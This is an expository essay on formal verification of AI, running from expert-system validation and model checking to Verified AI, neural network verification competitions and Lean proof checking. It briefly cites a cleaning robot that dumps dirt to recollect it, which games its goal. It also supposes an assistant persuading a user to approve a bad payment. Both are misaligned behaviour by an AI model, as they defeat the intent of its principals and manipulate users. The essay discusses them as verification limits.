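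Barr and Klavans concluded that much of this evaluation was validation in Gonzalez and Barr's sense, because researchers gave a program test inputs and compared its output with what people had produced. In 1980, for example, evaluators of a translation system called TAUM-AVIATION compared its raw output with several human translations, and potential users then rated and ranked revised versions of both. Barr and Klavans consider this essentially the same method as the MYCIN study. The judges no longer had to be specialists, though, since almost anyone who uses a language can often judge it. Their verdict could also depend on the translation's purpose, since one good enough for general readers might not satisfy an expert.

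Evaluation could also cover the first part of verification if researchers chose their tests from the specification. Barr and Klavans said researchers had neglected to check whether the knowledge in the program was consistent and complete. They proposed measuring which parts of a program the tests had used and adding test cases until the coverage was adequate. They had chosen a commercial tool to do this for an indexing program written in C, and planned to build another for programs that search text for patterns. The work was at an early stage, with no results yet.

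This proposal changed verification of consistency from a static check to a form of structure-based testing. Such testing can show that every part of a program has run, but it can miss a contradiction between two parts that run in different tests.

Barr and Klavans themselves describe a fault that such testing might miss. A language program may have a grammar, which records how sentences are built, and a parser, which uses the grammar to analyse them. Testing each by running it with the other can miss mistakes, because developers usually build the two together and a mistake in one easily carries over to the other, so that they agree even though both are wrong. Barr and Klavans thought finding such errors would need a different approach to testing, which they left to future research.

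## Verified AI as correctness against a mathematical specification

If a language program's grammar and parser share a mistake, an independent specification of what the program should do could expose it. Most expert systems also lacked such a specification, and Lydiard argued in 1992 that the lack of a clear specification caused most of the problems specific to verifying and validating these systems.

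Companies often wanted expert systems for work that depended on practitioners' skill. An experienced loader may see at once that a stack of crates won't hold, without having put into words what makes it look unsafe. According to Lydiard, it was often impossible even to determine which information might be relevant, let alone how to combine it. Conventional software projects also had inadequate specifications, but less often.

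### Formal specifications for expert systems

Meseguer and Preece nevertheless wanted developers to write specifications in logic, to check more than whether the rules contradict each other. They distinguished a "black box" specification, which gives the required relation between inputs and outputs, from a "glass box" specification, which describes how the program is to achieve it. For the lorry program, the black box specification might require the loads on the two sides to differ by no more than 300 kg. The glass box specification might be to place the crates alternately on the left and right in the order they arrive.

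A prover can compare these two descriptions before anyone writes a rule. If crates of 500, 250, 500 and 250 kg arrive in that order, the procedure puts 1,000 kg on the left and 500 kg on the right. The glass box fails because of this 500 kg difference, even though the crates could be split into 750 kg on each side. After correcting the procedure, the developers still have to show that the finished program follows it.

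Several difficulties help explain why few proofs followed. Special-purpose languages for specifying expert systems, such as DESIRE and KARL, mostly lacked well-developed proof techniques. General-purpose languages such as Z and VDM had such techniques, but applying them to expert systems took a great deal of labour. Developers could run some specifications as programs and compare their results with the finished system's, but the languages that allowed this could handle only finite sets of possibilities. Subject specialists would struggle with the notation, so Meseguer and Preece expected them to inspect a less formal description instead. Programmers also translated most specifications into code by hand and could make mistakes, so testing was still necessary.

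Some tasks could not be formally specified at all. For complex systems, Meseguer and Preece considered specifying separate aspects in "mini-models". The freight company could specify the balance of the load this way and leave the protection of fragile goods to human judgement. This would make a proof more feasible, but "verified" would then apply only to the balance.

### Model checking and NASA's Remote Agent

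By the mid-2000s, researchers had better tools for proving properties of AI software. In *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, Menzies and Pecheur (2004) reviewed methods for checking complex, model-based and nondeterministic systems, including systems that adapt as they run. They argued that such systems needed more than the usual tests, and used NASA's Remote Agent as an example.

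The Remote Agent software controlled the space probe Deep Space One during an experiment about 60 million miles from Earth. One part planned the probe's activities, another carried out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults. Engineers had tested the software extensively for a year, but it froze when NASA first put it in control. Two parts of the program running at the same time had interacted in an order that never occurred during testing. NASA restarted the software two days later, and it completed all its objectives. A second copy would have given little protection, because it would have contained the same design error.

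Menzies and Pecheur ordered the available methods by how strong a result they give and how much expertise they usually require: testing, run-time monitoring, static analysis, model checking and theorem proving. Run-time monitoring checks a program's behaviour while it runs, so it covers only the runs that somebody observes. Researchers used it with automatically generated tests on the 35,000-line controller of NASA's K9 planetary rover and found a flaw in how the controller interpreted plans. The same flaw occurred in field tests before anyone fixed it.

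Model checking explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. Suppose one task on a spacecraft takes control of the camera and then the antenna, while another takes the antenna and then the camera. Each keeps the devices until it has used both. The two tasks can reach six states:

| First task holds | Second task holds | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | either task takes its first device |
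| camera | nothing | first task takes the antenna, or second task does |
| nothing | antenna | second task takes the camera, or first task does |
| both | nothing | first task finishes and releases both |
| nothing | both | second task finishes and releases both |
| camera | antenna | nothing: each waits for the other |

Two tasks each need both a camera and an antenna, and the specification requires that some task can always proceed. A model checker finds a state that violates this requirement and prints the steps that lead to it. The first task takes the camera, then the second takes the antenna, and each waits for the device the other holds. Tests miss this deadlock if one task always happens to take both devices before the other starts.

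Requirements about the order of events need a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. If p means "some task can proceed", the formula □p means that p is true in every future state. Menzies and Pecheur warned that encoding more complicated requirements might take PhD-level mathematical expertise, although other researchers had collected standard patterns to make this easier.

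The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no variables has up to 2³⁰ states (about 1.1 billion), and one with 60 has up to 2⁶⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁸). Analysts therefore simplify the model, run the checker, and revise the model if the search takes too long or the results are unhelpful. If they leave out something relevant, a proof about the model may not apply to the program. If the model is still too large to search completely, the checker can look for errors but cannot prove that there are none.

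Menzies and Pecheur pointed out that some AI systems, such as Remote Agent's diagnostic program, already contain an explicit model of the equipment. Such models are often simple enough for a model checker to use with only minor changes. Pecheur and Simmons had verified models for autonomous diagnosis this way. A neural network's weights are not an explicit model of this kind.

### Verification and validity in 2015

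Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark returned to proof in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an agenda for making AI safe and useful. They defined verification as the problem of proving that a system satisfies desired formal properties, and validity as ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't also behave in unwanted ways. These two problems correspond to Boehm's two questions, but verification now required formal properties.

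They explained that a theorem about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Even if the theorem is proved, the system can fail people if the assumptions are false or if it satisfies the requirements but does something undesirable. In a standard textbook example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to collect as much dirt as possible empties its bin on the floor and collects the same dirt again.

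They also noted that programmers of conventional software usually know what kind of machine it will run on, while a robot's designer knows the robot's surroundings only in part. It might therefore be more practical to prove that a robot acts correctly given the information it has. But such a proof doesn't show that a person is safe if the robot's sensors fail to register them.

### System, environment and property

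Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, used the name "Verified AI" for the goal of proving AI systems correct and set out a research programme for it. In their formulation, a verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property φ that the system must satisfy. Seshia's slides write the question as "Does S || E satisfy φ?", where || means that the system and the environment run together. The verifier returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample.

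The main example in "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" is a car's automatic emergency braking system. A camera sends images to a neural network, which identifies objects ahead. A controller applies the brakes based on the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The car's movement then changes the next image, so verification has to cover the network, the controller, the car and its surroundings together.

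For a simple version, suppose the obstacle is stationary and the car must stay at least 2 metres from it. If d is the distance in metres, then φ is □(d ≥ 2). A car travelling at v metres per second covers vr metres before its brakes act, where r is the delay in seconds, and v²/(2a) metres while braking at a constant deceleration of a metres per second squared. To satisfy φ, the network must report the obstacle while its distance is still at least

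D = vr + v²/(2a) + 2.

With v = 20, r = 0.5 and a = 8, D is 10 + 25 + 2 = 37 metres. If v is 10 metres per second instead, D is 13.25 metres. At 10 metres per second, the network could therefore miss an obstacle 30 metres away without violating φ, but at 20 it could not.

### Modelling the road and other drivers

The calculation assumes that the road is dry. On a wet road where a = 4, the car needs 62 metres to stop, so an obstacle that the network reports at 37 metres may be too close. The first of Seshia and colleagues' five challenges is to model an environment whose relevant features the developer may not be able to list. A device driver interacts with the rest of a computer through a well-defined interface, but a car can encounter unfamiliar objects and people whose intentions are unclear.

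Verifiers often deal with missing information by allowing more behaviour than is possible. A proof that holds for this larger set also covers the real behaviour. The method can become useless in traffic, because if every nearby car may swerve at any moment, the verifier can always construct an accident. A probabilistic model avoids some false alarms but depends on estimates. For example, if drivers gave way in 90% of simulator trials, real drivers may still give way at a different rate.

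Seshia and colleagues recommend three approaches:

- Work out from the system itself which assumptions are sufficient to guarantee φ, make them as weak as possible, and monitor them while the system runs.
- Learn models of human behaviour from data, starting from what experts and psychologists know, and update them during use.
- Use probabilities where developers can estimate them reliably, include the uncertainty in those estimates, and allow all possible behaviour elsewhere.

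In the braking example, a monitor could estimate the road's grip. If it detected that a had fallen from 8 to 4, the car could slow from 20 to about 14.8 metres per second, the highest speed at which 37 metres would still be enough. Seshia and colleagues had extracted monitorable assumptions only in very simple cases. Real sensors would also have to detect a wet road early enough for the car to slow down.

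### Specifying what the network should recognise

The second challenge is the lack of a specification. Seshia and colleagues say that defining a pedestrian mathematically is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Machine-learning developers usually rely on labelled examples instead. Photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians show what the network should do with those photographs, while a formal specification covers every permitted input. The labels also depend on human judgement, as the standard in the MYCIN study did.

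Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole system first, as in the calculation above. The developer can specify a safe distance in metres and derive from it when the network must report an obstacle, without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This specifies the network only partially, but it identifies which of the network's mistakes matter for safety.

This is a considerable improvement for braking, but some of the difficulty moves into the model of the environment, which still has to describe how people, animals and other obstacles appear to the camera in different conditions. The safety property also leaves out some of what drivers want. A car that brakes sharply for every shadow could keep its distance from everything ahead and still cause a collision behind it.

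A requirement can also be met to different degrees. A journey with a minimum distance of 5 metres and one with 2.1 metres both satisfy φ, but the first is safer. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest specifications that combine a yes-or-no answer with a number. Here the number could be the smallest value of d − 2 during the journey, which is 3 in the first case, 0.1 in the second and negative if the car comes too close. Where developers can't write a requirement directly, programs might infer one from data or demonstrations, which Seshia and colleagues call specification mining, although a requirement inferred from careless drivers might allow careless driving.

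### Simplifying the network and searching for failures

The third challenge is to model systems that learn. The networks that Seshia and colleagues used for this kind of braking system had up to 60 million parameters. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Some systems also continue to learn after installation, so developers must anticipate the changes or repeat the verification.

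For this problem, Seshia and colleagues recommend replacing the network with a simpler model that preserves the relevant behaviour, and designing learning systems to provide explanations that a verifier can use. They also recommend varying meaningful features of a scene, such as the positions of cars, instead of arbitrary pixels. There are far fewer such features than pixels, and an engineer can more easily interpret a failure involving a dark car at dusk than one involving a few altered pixels. But this approach requires a rendering program to turn each scene description into an image, and the results apply to real roads only to the extent that these images resemble what the camera would record.

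The fourth challenge is to make design and verification efficient enough for large systems. No algorithm can settle every verification question for systems of this complexity, so Seshia and colleagues also look for better ways to find failures. An optimisation program could vary the obstacle's position and the time of day to look for the lowest value of d − 2, and a negative value gives a counterexample.

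They also propose generating varied test scenes under three kinds of constraint. A hard constraint might forbid overlapping cars, a soft one might require most scenes to resemble real traffic, and a third might keep the generator from repeating a few scenes. Developers could add the failures they find to the training data.

Verifiers of conventional software often divide a large program into parts, prove that each part gives certain results under certain assumptions, and then combine the proofs. This method is hard to apply to the braking system because the network has no complete specification. Seshia and colleagues want to infer what each part must do from an analysis of the whole. Combining two sensors raises a similar problem. A camera and a laser scanner may each satisfy its specification under separate assumptions, but the developer still has to establish when the two together make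 the car more reliable.

### Building correct systems and monitoring them

For the fifth challenge, Seshia and colleagues ask whether developers could build AI systems to be correct from the start instead of checking them afterwards. They think this may be the hardest of the five, because a complete solution depends on solving the other four. One approach, formal inductive synthesis, joins a learning program to a checker. For the braking system it might work like this:

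1. The learning program produces a network from the available examples.
2. The checker looks for a scene in which the network's mistake causes the car to violate φ.
3. If it finds one, it returns the scene as a new example and the learning program tries again.
4. The process ends when the checker proves φ, or when the developers run out of time or ideas.

If the checker can only search for failures, the process may end with neither a counterexample nor a proof. Other methods confine learning to a region that developers have already calculated to be safe. For example, a learning program could adjust how smoothly the car brakes but not the latest point at which braking starts.

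Seshia and colleagues expect such methods to need support while the system runs. In one design, called Simplex, a simpler, formally verified controller takes over from a complex one when necessary. The braking system might rely on its network in ordinary conditions and slow the car when a monitor can no longer confirm the assumptions behind the proof. This limits how much of the network anyone needs to verify. But the monitor must recognise the danger in time, and the backup must have a safe action available. Seshia and colleagues consider turning assumptions into monitors and devising suitable responses to be largely unsolved problems.

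Researchers in the group developed two open-source tools based on these principles, VerifAI and Scenic, and report applying them to industrial-scale systems in autonomous driving and aerospace. This is evidence that the methods are practical, though Seshia and colleagues call the results "but a start".

### From "provably correct" to "strong, ideally provable"

The original version of July 2016 defined Verified AI as the goal of designing systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematically specified requirements. By July 2020 Seshia and colleagues had weakened the goal to systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness". They do not explain the new wording specifically, and note only in a general footnote that the latest version reflects how their view of the challenges and approaches has evolved.

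In discussing monitoring, Seshia and colleagues argue that even if researchers solve all the problems of specification and verification, probably nobody will be able to prove an AI system unconditionally safe. Some situations will always lie outside the proof. This may be why their goal does not require complete proof, since that requirement might exclude the systems they most wanted to improve.

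The change affects what developers could reasonably call verified. Suppose they have a precise specification for the braking system and have searched a million simulated scenes without finding a violation. They have not proved the car correct, so it does not meet the 2016 standard. Under the later wording they could argue that their assurance is strong, especially since Seshia and colleagues count simulation guided by a formal specification as a formal method. But the definition does not set a threshold for strong assurance. In both versions "Verified AI" also names a goal, so work towards it does not mean any particular system has achieved it.

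The July 2022 journal version, which Seshia discusses in CACM's video *Toward Verified AI*, keeps the weaker wording. An undated talk abstract by Seshia, in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, instead has "strong, verified assurances of correctness", which is less informative because it uses "verified" to define "verified". All these versions retain the mathematically specified requirements, so even the weaker definition excludes a system tested only against experts' opinions.

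Researchers continued to ask how much they could prove. In a survey of verification methods for autonomous systems that use learned perception, Mitra et al. also start from a system, an environment and a property. They write that simulation alone may not be enough where safety is critical, but that proofs are hard to scale up even without the learned part. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) raise the question of what can be proved in the title of their paper, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

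### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Russell, Tegmark and Seshia extended the goal to AI systems with much broader abilities. Their proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that people can check. The first two correspond closely to E and φ.

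The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, a verifier might prove that the probability of an unacceptable outcome is below one in a million according to the world model. This still requires more than finding no problems in tests, but the bound is only as reliable as the model. If the model gives the wrong probability of a wet road, the actual risk can be much higher than the bound even though the proof is valid.

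Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions and not directly to the physical world. He doubted that anyone could model the most serious threats from AI accurately enough, or measure the starting conditions well enough, to obtain strong guarantees. For example, proving that a machine will never make dangerous DNA would require predicting how every sequence it could make would affect the human body.

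Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that the approach does not need a complete and perfectly accurate model of the world, because a cautious model can allow for what people don't know. This is a good answer for some limited tasks. For example, a DNA machine could refuse every sequence outside a short approved list, so its developers would not have to predict the effects of all the others. They would still need good reason to think the approved sequences were safe, and the machine would be less useful to researchers who wanted new sequences.

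Even with a cautious world model, developers still have to write the safety specification. For a braking system they can start with a distance in metres, but "causes no harm" has no such simple measure for an assistant that answers questions about medicine, law and family quarrels. Advice that helps one person may injure another. The assistant's developers face the difficulty that Lydiard described in 1992, but over a much wider range of tasks. They can prove narrower properties, for instance that the assistant never sends a payment without the user's approval, but it could still persuade the user to approve a bad one.

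## Proofs about neural networks and about their outputs

Most properties that researchers have proved about neural networks are much narrower than "causes no harm". A typical one is that, for every input in a certain range, the output of a single network with fixed weights stays within a certain limit. In Seshia and colleagues' terms, the environment E is only that range of inputs.

The networks in these proofs mostly use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is called active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. In each state, the output is a linear function of z, which is easy to reason about, but a prover often can't determine in advance which state a unit will be in.

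### A proof for a network with two units

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. Trying x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gives no value above 0.5, but infinitely many inputs in between remain untested.

Interval arithmetic covers them all by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers:

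1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is at most the largest value of the first unit minus the smallest value of the second, which is 1 − 0 = 1.

This proves that y ≤ 1, which is true but not enough. The third step combines two values that never occur together, because the first unit outputs 1 only when x is 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is 0.5 or less.

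Splitting the range at 0.5 removes the problem:

- If x ≤ 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, both units pass on their sums, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The two cases cover every permitted input, and the maximum is 0.5, so the property holds. If the property had been y ≤ 0.4, x = 0.45 in the first case would have been a counterexample.

Each unit that can be active or inactive doubles the number of possible cases, so n units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. The two units here have four combinations, but only two are possible because x is never negative. For 300 units, the limit is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

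A fast method for verifying every ReLU network is unlikely to exist, because *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that such a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 for false or 1 for true. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can contain one such unit for each of m conditions and add up the results. The total can reach m only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Finding such a choice is a famous problem with no known method that is fast in every case, and a fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would solve it.

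### Local robustness

Local robustness is the property that researchers most often try to prove about image classifiers. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it assigns every input within ε of x the same class as x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single number in the input. Under this measure, the network must assign x′ and x the same class whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

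Suppose the two-unit network classifies an input as "stop" when y is above 0.4. At x = 0.7 it is robust for ε = 0.2, because every input from 0.5 to 0.9 gives y = 0.5. At x = 0.45 it isn't robust even for ε = 0.1, because x′ = 0.35 gives y = 0.35, which changes the class.

Researchers became interested in this property because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. A program can often find such a change by searching, but a failed search doesn't show that none exists.

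### From 20 hidden units to ACAS Xu

In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early verifier for neural networks. According to Katz and colleagues, it worked on networks whose units apply a smooth S-shaped curve. Pulina and Tacchella replaced the curve with straight segments and gave the result to a general-purpose solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. If the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real curve, they made the segments shorter and tried again. They could handle networks with at most 20 hidden units, which are the units between the input and the output.

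Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built at Stanford, handled 300 units. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the sum z and the output of each unit as separate quantities and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting that unit five times. Many units never reach this point. In the experiments, the number of units split at any one time stayed well below 300, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

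The 300-unit networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this can't rule out errors between the tested points.

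They checked ten properties. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
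| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | no answer for the 1 network tried | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for the 1 network tried | 11 hours |

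The last counterexample exposed a real fault. The network's advice differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row reflected the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. This behavior was later judged acceptable, which meant the requirement it violated was unnecessary.

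None of these results shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left combining their method with a model of flight to future work.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness for one network at five arbitrary points. At the first point, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find an input within 0.05 that changed the advice, and about ten minutes to prove there was none within 0.025. Global robustness, a stronger property, requires any two similar inputs to give similar outputs. To check it, the prover has to compare two copies of the network over all inputs, which they managed only for small networks.

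### The 2026 competition

Developers of such tools have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, in which eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Several of the report's co-authors had entered tools themselves, but the organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost and published the results and the scoring programs.

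The ACAS Xu networks have become an easy test. The competition used 186 combinations of a network and one of the original ten properties, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The original runs had taken between seconds and days, and some never finished. Faster computers account for part of the improvement, but the methods have changed too.

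The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, avoids many splits by replacing undecided units with straight lines. The two-unit network shows how this works. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is never less than αz. Since x is never negative, it follows that

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic. With α = 1, it is always 0.5, and the proof is complete without splitting. For a large network, α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor to search for good slopes for many units at once. It splits units into cases only where the lines remain too loose.

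In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage depends heavily on which problems the participants proposed and voted for. Almost a third of them came from one set about very small text classifiers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline, solved 46%. Results for particular sets give a better idea of what is difficult:

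| Problem set | Parameters in the largest network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

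VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the competition, and four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 properties. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters but were much harder to verify. One reason is that transformers use more complicated functions than ReLU. Another is that the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed those that a simple method could solve, whereas some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. For the traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but did not prove robustness around any of the chosen images.

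### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have faults. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted 1,135 incorrect answers from eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of these, and its developer attributes its poor results partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for output. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The total also includes missing counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many times a tool claimed to have proved something false.

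The organisers could check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they had no comparable way to check a claimed proof. A valid counterexample from another tool showed that one tool's proof was wrong, but if no tool found one, a false proof could go unnoticed. To expose such cases, the α,β-CROWN team contributed SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which they had hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches were unlikely to find. This applied the seeded-fault method from the expert-system experiments to the verifiers themselves. α,β-CROWN made its only error on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT made eight there.

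On the competition's vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123 and no other tool claimed more than 111. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of ACT's claims, but the set contained hardly any problems with known counterexamples, and the people who proposed it warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. In another set, ACT gave wrong answers to seven of the eight problems for which other tools had found counterexamples. The competition's results therefore don't show whether ACT's 200 claimed proofs reflect a real advance or an undetected fault.

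A proof certificate would remove the need to trust the verification tool. The tool would output its reasoning in a form that a separate, much simpler program could check step by step. For the two-unit network, the certificate could consist of the slope α = 1, and the checker would confirm that ReLU(z) ≥ z and that x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. For a large network, the certificate might have to list thousands of cases. Katz and colleagues suggested such externally checkable proofs in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues still describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

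### Exact arithmetic and the deployed program

Even a correct certificate may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because the proof may assume exact real numbers. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation.

Suppose a unit in a neural network adds three numbers, x, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, and then applies ReLU. In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, so a prover can show that the output is at least 0.6 for every x between 0.6 and 1. In the common 32-bit format, however, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. For x = 0.8, a program that adds from left to right rounds 16,777,216.8 down to 16,777,216, subtracts the same amount and outputs 0. The same happens for every x between 0.6 and 1, so the program violates the property even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.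 A program that adds the two large numbers first outputs 0.8, so the same network can give different results on two machines that add in a different order.

Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors matter most when an output is very close to the limit or when two classes have almost the same score.

The verifier also rounds its calculations. Reluplex might need millions of steps for a large network, and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating point. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them. Some later tools account for rounding explicitly. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim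 that its proofs remain valid in floating point when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not when it uses a graphics processor.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which tool is right in a competition. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that missed a limit by a small tolerance. The two-unit network never outputs more than 0.5, so a tool can correctly prove that y stays below 0.5001. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit an input with y = 0.5 as a counterexample, and both would be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and calculated the output with one fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample whose output met the conditions only within 0.0001 still earned points but no longer counted against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that in such borderline cases, whether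 a counterexample is valid always depends on the software that runs the network.

### What robustness around an input leaves open

A local robustness proof covers far more inputs than any test could. In one of the competition's image sets, each picture has 3,072 colour values. If every value may go up or down by one step out of 255, the proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, pictures. But these all look like the same photograph to a person, and they almost certainly don't include a picture of the same object from another angle.

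Some researchers have chosen more meaningful changes. In the MetaRoom problems, an indoor robot's camera moves or turns slightly, and tools proved that the classification stays the same in 93 of 100 cases. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

The definition doesn't require the classification to be right, either. A network that classifies every picture as a cat is perfectly robust. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so a developer could prove one of them robust around a picture that it misclassifies. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness. One network in the 2026 problems classified 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes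 of up to 2/255. For the same type of network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Developers may have to accept more mistakes on ordinary pictures to get proofs that cover larger changes.

Certified accuracy is still a statistic about test pictures. The developer has no proof for a new photograph from a car's camera unless a verifier runs on that photograph too, and even then the correct label may be unknown. The car's safety also depends on how the braking system uses the network's output. The ACAS Xu properties are more useful because they cover whole regions of possible encounters and state which advice is wrong there. The engineers could write them because distance, angle and speed are meaningful quantities, unlike the brightness of a pixel.

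### Language models

The language models behind today's assistants are transformers, and the largest are far bigger than any network in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team had to make even the vision transformers unusually small, with two or three layers, so that the tools might be able to verify them.

In the text-classifier problems, a language model converts a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list, for instance according to whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Only the small network is verified. The developers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The property to be proved is that the small network classifies every point in the box the same way. A proof doesn't cover a rewording that the language model places outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that corresponds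 to no sentence. Tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The people who proposed the set suggest using such classifiers to screen what users send to a larger system, which would itself remain unverified.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify a property of a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The property is that small changes to the numbers representing a text don't alter which word or word fragment the model chooses next from its vocabulary of 50,257. The method estimates how much the output could change and multiplies this by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a search for counterexamples showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, no certificate failed in 150 tests on GPT-2 and 300 on a smaller model, but the share of cases certified for one size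 of change fell from 54% to 40%. The choice of factor is therefore supported by testing, not by proof. Even a correct certificate covers only the choice of one word or fragment after one text, not whether the full answer is true or harmless.

### Checking the output instead of the model

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by proving something about the model's output. For example, somebody could ask a language model to prove in Lean that y ≤ 0.6 for the two-unit network. Lean is a language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A comparatively small program called the kernel does the final checking. Lean rejects the proof if it skips a case. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is verified, whether a person or an unreliable model wrote it, and nobody has to examine the model's weights.

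The person still has to read the theorem. Suppose the model or the user mistypes the condition on x as "x is at least 1 and at most 0". No number satisfies this, so anything follows from it, and Lean would accept a valid but useless proof that y is below −7. Similarly, a checker can confirm a proof that a program written by a model meets its specification, but it does not check any requirement missing from the specification.

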